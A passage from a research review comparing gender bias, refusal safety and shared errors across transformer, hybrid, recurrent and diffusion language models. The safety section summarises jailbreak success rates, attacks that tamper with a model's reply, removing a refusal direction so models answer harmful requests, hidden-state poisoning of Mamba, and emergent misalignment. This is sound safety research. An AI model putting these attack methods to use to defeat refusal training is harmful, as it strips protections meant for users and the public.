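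Autoregressive transformers show the pattern too. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all now old models. The models' choice of pronouns for people in various jobs correlated with the share of women in those jobs in the US. How the researchers posed the question affected the results more than which model they tested.

### A hybrid and two diffusion models

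Google DeepMind's *RecurrentGemma* (2024) describes hybrid models trained on the same data as the Gemma transformers, but on fewer tokens (2 trillion, against 3 trillion for the smaller Gemma and 6 trillion for the larger). The table compares its bias scores with those in *Gemma* (2024), all for post-trained versions. BBQ asks questions about people from different groups. In its ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should decline to pick anyone. Winogender tests whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about jobs.

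| Test | Gemma 2B | RecurrentGemma 2B | Gemma 7B | RecurrentGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 45.9 | 43.4 | 49.7 | 39.5 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.0 | 71.1 | 86.1 | 67.1 |
| BBQ, answer given | 53.9 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 78.9 |
| Winogender | 50.1 | 54.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 |

*RecurrentGemma* treats higher scores as better on all four tests, the reverse of the original CrowS-Pairs, so these figures aren't comparable with those for BERT. Neither the transformers nor the hybrids are consistently less biased. The transformers do better on CrowS-Pairs and the hybrids do better on Winogender, while the better design on ambiguous BBQ depends on model size.

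Changing the training data instead of the architecture gives equally mixed results. On CrowS-Pairs, Gemma 7B differs more from Mistral 7B, a transformer from another company (16.9 points), than from RecurrentGemma 9B (10.2 points). On ambiguous BBQ, it differs less from Mistral (11.5 points) than from RecurrentGemma (19.0 points).

The hybrids are also a weak test of architecture here. Their attention layers cover the previous 2,048 tokens, and a CrowS-Pairs sentence is far shorter than that, so attention covers the whole input on these tests. Pythia and the Mamba models trained on the same corpus would be a better comparison, since Mamba has no attention and neither family has had post-training.

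In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured bias in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, separately from the procedure that turns the models' probabilities into text. They asked each model for a short story about a person in one of 60 occupations and, while the whole story was still blank, read off the probability that the first pronoun would be female. Across occupations, this probability correlated with women's share of US workers in each job at 0.80 for LLaDA and 0.76 for Dream. LLaDA is the more informative case because Dream started from the weights of an autoregressive model.

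This kind of correlation reflects how a model ranks jobs by probability, not the overall level of those probabilities. In one set of prompts, LLaDA gave a female manager a 66% probability, but its ranking of occupations still followed the labour statistics.

The stories were more stereotyped than the probabilities. At each step, LLaDA's default sampler draws a word for every blank, keeps the words with the highest probability and discards the rest. Suppose a blank has a 60% chance of "he" and a 40% chance of "she". When the sampler draws "she", it is more likely to discard the word and draw again later than when it draws "he". Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier word by about 2.3 in LLaDA, which would lower the chance of "she" from 40% to about 22%.

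The order in which a model fills in words has a separate effect on gender bias. Samplers that start with the positions where the model is most confident tend to write context that leans male before they reach the first pronoun. With LLaDA's default sampler, 21% of the stories about managers had a female manager, although the model's probability of a female manager was 66%. For occupations that the model rated as balanced, the share of male protagonists rose from 55% when the sampler kept one word per step to 80% when it kept four.

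The pretraining data and weights stayed the same, so the sampler caused these changes. Autoregressive models don't have this problem in the same form, because sampling each token from the model's predicted probabilities reproduces the model's own distribution. A diffusion model could therefore learn the same stereotype as an autoregressive transformer from the same text and still write more stereotyped stories.

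### Swapping the pronouns in the training text

All of these models learned from text with similar stereotypes, so finding the same bias in each of them can't prove that the text caused it. A direct test is to change the text and keep the network the same. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran this test on four transformers of that name, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the total, with the same documents in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21% of training this way.

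They measured the effect on WinoBias, a set of sentences about two people with different jobs. Given a sentence about a mover and a librarian, for example, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always chose the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias.

Swapping the pronouns lowered the score at every size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. On an unrelated test, the models were about as good as before at predicting the last word of a passage. Since the starting weights, the architecture and the rest of the text were the same, the change in pronouns must have caused the fall in bias, apart from any random variation between runs.

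One weakness is that the edit made nearly all pronouns feminine. A model that answered "her" to every question would score about 0.5 on a balanced set and count as unbiased, even if it still linked particular jobs to particular genders. (A score below 0.5 is harder to explain this way.)

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a more targeted version that deals with much of this objection. They used OLMo 2 transformers with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and edited only documents that mentioned a job for which the model showed bias. In one experiment they made the pronouns feminine in documents about stereotypically male jobs, and in another they made the pronouns masculine in documents about stereotypically female jobs.

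The model had to identify whom the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". Bias was the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that didn't. In both experiments and at both sizes, bias was lower than in models retrained on the original text. A general shift towards feminine pronouns couldn't explain both results.

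The edits covered a short stretch early in training, only 150 steps for the larger model. Nadkarni and colleagues do not claim that pronouns near job titles are the only cause. Associations learned from earlier text could also survive the edits.

Balanced text also reduces bias in masked transformers. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) reports that a measure of BERT's preference between "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08 after further training on gender-balanced text. ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT improved similarly.

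These experiments test two training objectives, but only on transformers. Repeating the pronoun swap on a Mamba model would show whether it changes that model's bias by the same amount.

### Bias that post-training leaves in place

Post-training can lower a bias score without removing the underlying association. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, models asked to name people in various jobs gave a fairly balanced mix of men and women. When the same models completed sentences about those jobs, their answers followed the actual gender distribution most closely.

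*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found a similar contrast with dialect. The researchers gave three models 15 pairs of matching sentences, one in standard American English and one in African American English. When asked how likely the speaker was to get into trouble, the models nearly always answered "unlikely" for both. When asked about the speaker's background, the models, especially Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2, inferred little formal education and a lower social class for the African American English speakers. The sample is tiny, and the study didn't compare the models before and after post-training, but one would expect this pattern if post-training had corrected the models' answers to the obvious question but not to the indirect one.

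On the BBQ benchmark, *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) found that the bias of LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B was concentrated in the same four categories: age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability. Tuning the models to reduce bias lowered their average bias but left the ranking of the categories largely unchanged.

Post-training doesn't always move bias scores in the same direction. It raised RecurrentGemma 2B's score on ambiguous BBQ from 62.6 to 71.1 but lowered the 9B model's from 95.9 to 67.1. That 28.8-point drop is larger than any gap between the hybrids and the transformers in the table. Differences in bias between two finished products may therefore reflect their post-training more than their architectures or pretraining data.

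### Why stereotypes are the best case for data

Before training, a network might link nurses with either women or men, depending on its random weights, because its architecture contains no information about nurses. When count-based vectors, masked and autoregressive transformers, and diffusion models all end up with the same link, the training text is the only plausible source of the link's direction, though the architecture and sampler can still affect its strength.

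The training objective also strongly rewards learning associations like this one. If a pronoun referring to a nurse is "she" 90% of the time, a model that ignores the job and gives "she" a 50% probability has an excess loss of 0.37 nats at every such pronoun. Sentences about people and their jobs are common, so this affects the average loss, unlike a failure on a prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 contexts. As with the disjoint sets of pictures, using a separate corpus from the same web would not remove the association. Employers who screen applicants with different models could then turn away the same people. Experiments on decision-makers with shared training data address this possibility directly.

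This argument is about the direction of bias, and the available tests are much worse at measuring its size. Bommasani and Liang review evidence that existing bias measures are brittle, unreliable and sometimes contradictory. Some earlier measures for word vectors did not correlate with employment trends, or correlated negatively. Bommasani and Liang also found that GPT-2's representations were more biased than its training text, but the text it generated was not.

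After critics questioned the validity of CrowS-Pairs, Biderman and colleagues used a revised version but still could not tell whether the swings in its scores during training were real changes or noise. In *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, Zalkikar and Chandra (2024) retrained models from the BERT and RoBERTa families on biased sentences and found that earlier measures, including the CrowS-Pairs score, could underestimate the added bias.

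The published results for CrowS-Pairs also suggest that mentioning a disadvantaged group may itself distort the score. In about 86% of the pairs, the more stereotyping sentence is about the disadvantaged group. A model could therefore score above 50 just by assigning the shared words a higher probability after any mention of such a group. In the other pairs, the sentence about the disadvantaged group goes against a stereotype, so the same tendency would lower the score. RoBERTa scored 66.3 on the first kind of pair and 51.4 on the second.

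Giving both kinds equal weight roughly cancels the tendency. The scores become 59.0 for BERT, 58.9 for RoBERTa and 65.5 for ALBERT, though these figures are uncertain because the second kind has only 218 pairs. RoBERTa's extra web text no longer seems to have made it more biased than BERT, but ALBERT, which learned from the same text as BERT, still seems more biased.

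## Safety tests of hybrid, recurrent and diffusion language models

Models pick up stereotypes from their pretraining text, but they learn to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 transformer gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test. After full post-training, the rate was 3.9% for the version that answers directly and 7.6% for the version that reasons first. The direct version's rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, but rose in a later stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

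All these versions share an architecture and pretraining data. If a hybrid and a transformer from different developers differ by 10 or 20 points on a safety test, post-training alone could explain the gap.

### Refusal rates overlap between architectures

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models with public weights on five sets of harmful prompts. Some were jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. The researchers ranked the models by attack success rate, the share of prompts that led to unsafe reasoning or an unsafe answer, under the most effective of several further attacks. The three safest models were the hybrid Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and two transformers from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

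A hybrid can therefore be as safe as the best transformers with public weights. But the version of Qwen3-Next that answers without reasoning first, which Alibaba made from the same pretrained base, was less safe than much smaller transformers such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Li and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of architecture because the developers' safety training isn't comparable.

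Comparing models from a single developer removes some of this difficulty. The table gives the success rates of two attacks on three Alibaba models, tested on SORRY-Bench with all three reasoning before they answered. One attack works through the user's prompt, and the other tampers with the model's reply.

| Model | Architecture | Attack through the prompt | Attack on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
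| Qwen3-30B-A3B, April 2025 | Transformer | 16.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, July 2025 | Transformer | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, September 2025 | Hybrid | 5.8% | 10.5% |

The two transformers differ by 15 points on one attack and 20 on the other. The hybrid differs from the newer transformer by less than 5 points on each attack, scoring higher on one and lower on the other.

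Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model, was unusually vulnerable to one family of disguised prompts, which multiplied its attack success rate by 4.4. But two methods from that family multiplied the rate for GPT-OSS-20B, which is not a hybrid, by 4.1, so the weakness isn't limited to hybrids.

Smaller models show the same overlap. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) measured how often five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, first asked plainly and then with one common kind of jailbreak.

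| Model | Architecture | Plain requests | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Transformer | 26.5% | 98.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space model | 10.5% | 98.0% |
| RWKV-6 7B | Recurrent | 3.0% | 47.5% |
| Zamba2 7B | Hybrid | 8.9% | 31.7% |

Under the jailbreak, Mistral and Falcon-Mamba did equally badly, while the two transformers were 73 points apart. State-space models also differ from one another. Falcon3-Mamba, a second state-space model, gave no unsafe answers to the plain requests. The jailbreak figure for RWKV-6 comes from only 40 prompts.

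Developers' own reports include one fairly close comparison between a transformer and a hybrid, both from IBM's Granite 4.0 family. VentureBeat describes the transformer, Micro, and the hybrid, H-Micro, as having 3 billion parameters each. H-Micro has attention in only 4 of its 40 layers. The model card for IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny* gives safety scores for both, where higher is safer. Micro scored 97.1 on SALAD-Bench and 86.1 on AttaQ, and H-Micro scored 96.3 and 84.4. Two larger hybrids in the family scored slightly higher than Micro on both tests. The gap between the two small models was much larger on a set of maths problems in several languages, where H-Micro scored 16 points higher.

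Google also used the same safety measures for its hybrid *RecurrentGemma* as for the Gemma transformers, and neither design was consistently less biased. These reports give only total scores and don't list which prompts each model failed on.

### Finding what triggers a refusal

Models that refuse equally often might still use different mechanisms to do so. In transformers, researchers have found a direction in representation space along which harmful and harmless prompts differ. Strengthening a model's activations along that direction makes it refuse more, and weakening them makes it refuse less. Some safety tools rely on this technique, called steering.

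Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, were early to test recurrent models, though the ones they used are now dated. They steered models towards or away from seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering affected these two behaviours less in the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 than in a Llama 2 transformer of the same size.

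The smaller pair of models tested by Paulo and colleagues makes architecture seem a less likely cause of the gap. Mamba and a transformer called BTLM, each with about 3 billion parameters, were pretrained on the same corpus and fine-tuned on the same data. Steering had little or no effect on refusal and sycophancy in either model. The gap between architectures appeared only in the larger pair, where the training also differed. Paulo and colleagues had fine-tuned RWKV on general chat data, while the Llama model was Meta's own chat version, trained to refuse. With little refusal training, RWKV may have had little refusal behavior for steering to change.

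In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction also controlled refusal in LLaDA and related diffusion models. They could find this direction even at tokens that come before the user's request. That usually doesn't work in an autoregressive transformer, where a token's representation contains no information about later text. In a model trained on English and Chinese, a direction found in one language also worked in the other. However, a direction from LLaDA did not work reliably in Llama 3.

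Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that how a model represents safety constraints depends on its architecture, but their experiment doesn't establish this. LLaDA is ita transformer too, and it differs from Llama 3 in its training objective, data and post-training. They also copied the direction from one model to the other without first aligning the models' representations, so the same transfer might fail between two autoregressive transformers that differed only in their random seed.

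Bosco and Srinivasan dealt with this problem by first aligning the two models. They gave both models the same prompts, collected the activations as the columns of matrices $X_s$ and $X_t$, and found the rotation $R$ that best matches one set to the other:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert_F .$$

They then applied this rotation to a transformer's refusal direction and removed the resulting direction from the second model. If that direction triggers refusals in the second model, removing it should make the model answer more harmful requests. As a control, they removed a random direction instead. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers.

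| Second model, and where the change was made | Unchanged | Transferred direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, the model's own refusal direction raised the rate to 41.5%, and the direction from Llama had about as much effect. The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker, since removing a random direction also did a lot of damage. In the hybrid, refusal seems to depend mostly on the Mamba layers.

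Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the architectures share one representation of refusal, which may be too strong. A rotation can turn any one direction into any other, and they fitted theirs on harmful and harmless prompts, so fitting it favored matching these two groups across models. When they tested the rotation on categories of harm left out of the fitting, a detector carried over from the transformer did nearly as well as the second model's own, but these categories still involve the same broad contrast between harmful and harmless. It is safer to conclude that all these models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones along some direction, and that this direction helps trigger refusals.

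The architectures did differ in where the researchers had to look for the refusal direction. Each layer computes an output and adds it to a running total that passes through the network. The direction was much more useful when they estimated it from a layer's output than from the running total, and the part of the layer that produces this output depends on the architecture. Safety tools may therefore need separate checks for each design. For example, a detector of harmful prompts at first wrongly flagged harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. Adding such prompts to its training data fixed this everywhere except at Zamba2's Mamba layers, where the detector still flagged every such prompt.

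### Safety training at the start of a reply

Safety training of autoregressive models mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation based on the training objective. Suppose training shows the model a refusal, and the model gives the next token of that refusal a probability $p$. The loss is $-\log p$. If $z$ is the token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities, then

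$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p).$$

Before safety training, a model might give "Sorry" a 5% probability as the first word of its reply to a harmful request. Training then pushes the model towards that word with a strength of 0.95. After "Sorry, I can't", the model might already give the next word a 98% probability, so the push is only 0.02. Training therefore mainly teaches the model to start a refusal and changes little about how it continues.

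Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for models that become almost certain of each later token. In two Llama models, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but stayed well short of certainty, so the effect should be milder in practice than in the proof. The researchers also found that interfering later in a reply can turn even a long refusal into a harmful answer.

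The argument uses only next-token probabilities, not attention, so Mamba models and hybrids should have the same weakness if they get the same kind of safety training. As with the reversal curse, replacing attention with recurrence would not remove a failure that comes from the training objective.

Diffusion models do not have to write the first token first, so their weak points may not be at the start of a reply. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, tampered with LLaDA's replies at different positions. Tampering at the start often failed because the model soon went back to refusing. Tampering in the middle led to harmful answers more often, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the middle tokens matter most for a diffusion model's safety. However, the middle is hard to reach by changing only the prompt. An automated attack limited to this succeeded 33% of the time when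 it targeted the start of the reply and 2% of the time when it targeted the middle.

Diffusion models differ less from autoregressive models than they appear to, because safety training seems to protect both mainly at the start of writing. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, measured the KL divergence between LLaDA's predictions before and after safety training, at each step of writing a harmful reply. The divergence was large in the first steps and then quickly shrank, whether the model filled in the tokens from left to right, at random or in order of confidence. Xie and colleagues found that LLaDA usually fills in a reply roughly from left to right, so the middle tokens come at later steps, when safety training has less effect.

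Diffusion models have a vulnerability of their own, because they can fill gaps in text that someone else has partly written. Jeung and colleagues tested an attack that exploits this. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, including after two kinds of further training.

| Model | Plain requests | Attack | Attack, after standard refusal training | Attack, after training designed for diffusion |
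|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6% | 82.9% | 79.6% | 1.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.7% | 82.7% | 80.6% | 3.5% |
| Dream | 0.2% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 0.0% |

Dream, which started from the weights of an autoregressive model, almost never complied with harmful requests without the attack, but it was as vulnerable to the attack as the other models. Standard refusal training hardly helped. Training the models to stop wherever harmful text appeared nearly eliminated the vulnerability, so the training objective made the attack possible but did not make its success inevitable.

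Autoregressive models have a related weakness when a service lets users write the beginning of the model's reply. In the tests by Li and colleagues, writing the beginning this way raised the average success rate of attacks by 35 to 41 percentage points.

### False answers and lost information

There is less evidence on truthfulness. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared hallucination, the tendency to state false or misleading information, in recurrent models and transformers. Both hallucinated, but they could differ significantly in when they did so and in how easily the researchers could induce particular kinds of hallucination. This is consistent with the theoretical limits on recall and state tracking.

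Paulo and colleagues also tested whether the right answer can still be read from a model's activations when the model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned Mamba, a recurrent model, and BTLM, a transformer with the same pretraining data, to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". In both models, a simple classifier trained only on the "Alice" prompts could still pick out the right answers on the "Bob" prompts. This method of detecting falsehoods therefore carried over from the transformer to the recurrent model, though only for models trained to answer wrongly in an artificial and very regular way.

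One failure seems to depend on architecture. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that some inputs make Mamba and the hybrid Jamba lose information from earlier in the prompt, while pure transformers are unaffected. The comparison doesn't fully isolate architecture, because the transformer trained on the same data as Mamba scored close to chance from the start, and the transformer that did well was trained differently.

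### Misconduct that spreads after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. If this happened only in transformers, a second architecture would be a useful safeguard against a contaminated fine-tuning dataset. No published study seems to have tested for emergent misalignment in a recurrent or diffusion language model.

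Research on the causes of emergent misalignment gives hints both for and against a role for architecture. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the attention heads that contribute most to the misconduct after different fine-tunings. Three of the top five heads were the same every time. Mamba has no attention heads, so if it develops the same misconduct, other parts of the network must produce it. Bosco and Srinivasan's results suggest this is possible, since refusal works in Falcon-Mamba without attention.

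Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task, but found no solution that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Both findings suggest that earlier training largely determines how the misalignment spreads. If so, a transformer and a hybrid with the same earlier training might go wrong on many of the same questions. This prediction could fail for a model that organises its activations differently.

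### The missing test on Olmo Hybrid

Few of these comparisons hold training constant. The developers of LLaDA and Dream have not published their safety training, and Bosco and Srinivasan had only one safety-trained version each of RWKV-6 and Zamba2. Most of the recurrent and diffusion models are also small. Correcting for size is hard because Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and safety, and in most of the families they tested, the larger models were more vulnerable. Diffusion models that started from transformer weights may have inherited some of the transformer's behavior. Dream's low rate on plain requests could come from those weights or from its own post-training, so it is weak evidence about diffusion.

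Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would allow a much better test. Merrill and colleagues gave both models the same data for instruction fine-tuning and for later training on pairs of better and worse answers. An earlier stage of reasoning training differed slightly because the hybrid also got examples of tool use. They did not test safety, which they name as a limitation.

Their other results show that the same post-training can affect two models differently. After instruction fine-tuning, both models scored 6.7% on the AIME 2024 maths competition. After further training on the same pairs of answers, the transformer scored 23.5% and the hybrid 10.1%. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, the hybrid's lead grew from 3.8 points to 13.0. Refusal could also change more in one model than in the other.

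Researchers could fill much of this gap by running SORRY-Bench on Olmo Hybrid after each of those two stages and comparing the results with Olmo 3 at the same stages. Merrill and colleagues found that the hybrid's scores fell sharply under some settings of the program that runs it, probably because rounding errors build up in the recurrent state. Unless researchers choose these settings carefully, they could mistake a software fault for an effect of architecture. They should also test a copy of Olmo 3 post-trained with another random seed, and record which requests each model answers unsafely.

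## How often different models make the same mistake

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) counted the mistakes shared by image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories. It compared 82 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Those classifiers are old now, but the study is still useful because it measures changes in random initialization, settings, architecture, objective and data against one reference model.

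### Image classifiers of similar accuracy

The reference was ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies 76.5% of the photographs correctly. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured error inconsistency, the share of photographs that exactly one of two models gets right:

$$\text{inconsistency} = P(A) + P(B) - 2\,P(A \text{ and } B),$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the models' error rates. If two models each fail on 5% of inputs and both fail on 2%, their error inconsistency is 6%. Differences in accuracy also affect this number, so the main comparison used only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the reference and the second model when the researchers averaged their outputs.

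| What differs from the reference | Models | Error inconsistency | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 1 | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Training settings | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

The best combination paired ResNet-50 with ALIGN, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web. ALIGN was right 75.5% of the time on its own, but the two together reached 83.4%.

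We can also use the accuracies and inconsistencies to calculate the share of ResNet-50's failures that a second model repeats. A ResNet-50 trained from a new random start repeated about 83% of them. ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on the same pictures, repeated about 73%, and ALIGN repeated about 53%. If the failures were independent, the share would be about 25%. The 17 models in the architecture group repeated from about 70% to 79%.

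The dataset group changes several things at once, so the order of the groups does not by itself show that data matter more than architecture. The group's three highest scores belong to ALIGN and two versions of CLIP, a similar model from OpenAI. All three learned to match pictures with captions rather than to predict labels. ALIGN and one version of CLIP also had no training on ImageNet's labels, so they could not learn patterns in how its images were labelled. The fourth model, ViT-S/16, learned from labels, as the reference did, but on a larger version of ImageNet. Its inconsistency was 12.5%, lower than the 14.7% of ViT-B/16, which had the same training data as the reference. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that the models with the most inconsistent errors tend to differ in both objective and data.

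The kinds of picture each model handled well are better evidence for the role of data. CLIP did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature. The same split appeared between CLIP and SimCLR, which has an objective related to CLIP's but was trained on ImageNet pictures. A model that differed from ResNet-50 only in architecture had strengths that did not follow any particular group of categories.

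Adding a second model can therefore improve accuracy even if that model is much weaker. One version of CLIP was right only 63.3% of the time, but adding it to ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. CKA scores, which measure how similar models' internal representations are, did not correlate well with how consistently the models made the same mistakes.

### Sharing examples and sharing a base model

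Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied the problem from the point of view of someone who faces several automated decisions. If every employer's model rejects the same applicant, that person gets no interviews, however accurate the models are on average. For two models, the researchers' measure is

$$H = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)},$$

the rate at which both fail a person divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. When two models each fail on 5% of people and both fail on 2%, $H$ is 8.

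Researchers used records of German loans, answers to a US census survey and data on law students to test the effect of shared training data. Two or three models each predicted something different about the same person, such as whether a borrower was a good credit risk or whether the amount borrowed exceeded 2,000. In one version, all the models learned from the same people, while in the other, each learned from a separate random sample of the same dataset.

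Sharing the training examples usually raised $H$ but left the models' error rates almost the same, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, partly because few people are failed by every model, and small changes can shift their number a lot. The gap in $H$ closed as the training sets grew. This fits the results for image generators, where two large samples from one source produced nearly the same model.

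In the census data, $H$ was close to 1 when the researchers compared racial groups but higher when they compared individuals. Comparing only racial groups can therefore hide that models repeatedly fail the same people.

Sharing a base model gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues trained models, either from scratch or starting from CLIP, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than those built on CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the small celebrity dataset, while CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so. If so, this result is another effect of shared data.

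How developers adapted the base model also affected how uniform the failures were. Training only a new final layer on top of CLIP made failures more uniform than retraining the whole network did, and the same was true of RoBERTa, a language model, on four text tasks. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged gave about the same uniformity as retraining all of them, so the number of shared parameters is a poor measure of how much two models have in common.

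### Cases in which architecture matters more

A small study of the stock market suggests the opposite. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction*, Weinberg (2025) trained five kinds of model, including a recurrent network, a transformer and two methods based on decision trees, on each of seven financial series. The series included share indices, gold and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. Predictions from models of the same kind trained on different series had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.38 for models of different kinds.

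Weinberg also reports that a vote among the seven best models was right on 60.1% of days, compared with 52.8% for a vote among recurrent networks trained on different series. This comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the seven models also differed in data and, unlike the networks in the other vote, were chosen for their accuracy.

The test set had only 286 predictions, and the winning vote got about nine more right than the best single model. A standard 95% interval for the vote's accuracy runs from about 54% to 66%, which includes the best single model's 57.0%. The models also may not all have predicted the same thing, since Weinberg describes some as predicting the VIX rather than share prices. The correlations are more informative than the vote, but they measure agreement across all predictions, including correct ones, and not just shared mistakes.

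For *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 small photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of simpler neural networks and decision trees. Correlations were more widespread among eight language models that the researchers fine-tuned to judge the tone of financial news. They attribute this to the models' common transformer design, though the models had probably also been pretrained on much of the same web text.

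Both studies used small training sets, and daily share prices carry very little signal, so a model's inductive bias had more influence on its answers. The models also differed far more in design than a transformer and a hybrid do. These results suggest that architecture matters when data are scarce, but they provide little evidence about whether it matters for common facts in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

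### Wrong answers that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of released language models. It covers hundreds of models but predates today's leading systems. The researchers used published answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two leaderboards. For questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong option.

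On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 13%, since most questions had ten options. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, against 33% by chance. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than they would by chance.

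Random choice is a low bar, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and any model that gets it wrong picks one of them 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. Two models that choose independently would agree on

$$0.75^2 + 2 \times 0.125^2 \approx 59\%$$

of their joint errors, nearly the figure on HELM. A misconception that is common on the web could make an option tempting, and then shared data would be the cause. But an option could also attract models because it is almost right or because the answer key is wrong.

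This matters for one of the survey's main findings, that more accurate models agree more on their errors. The table gives the results of a regression that predicts a pair's agreement from what the models have in common. An increase of 0.01 is one percentage point. The last row combines three of the published coefficients.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of average accuracy, nothing in common | 0.398 | 0.602 |
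| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | Not included |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +0.050 | +0.136 |

Accurate models may be converging on the same flaws, or their shared mistakes may partly reflect problems with the tests. As models improve, they get the fair questions right, and a growing share of their remaining "errors" may come from ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys. Good models would have sound reasons to give the same answers in those cases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be closer to correct, so better models may choose them more often.

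### What "same architecture" means in the survey

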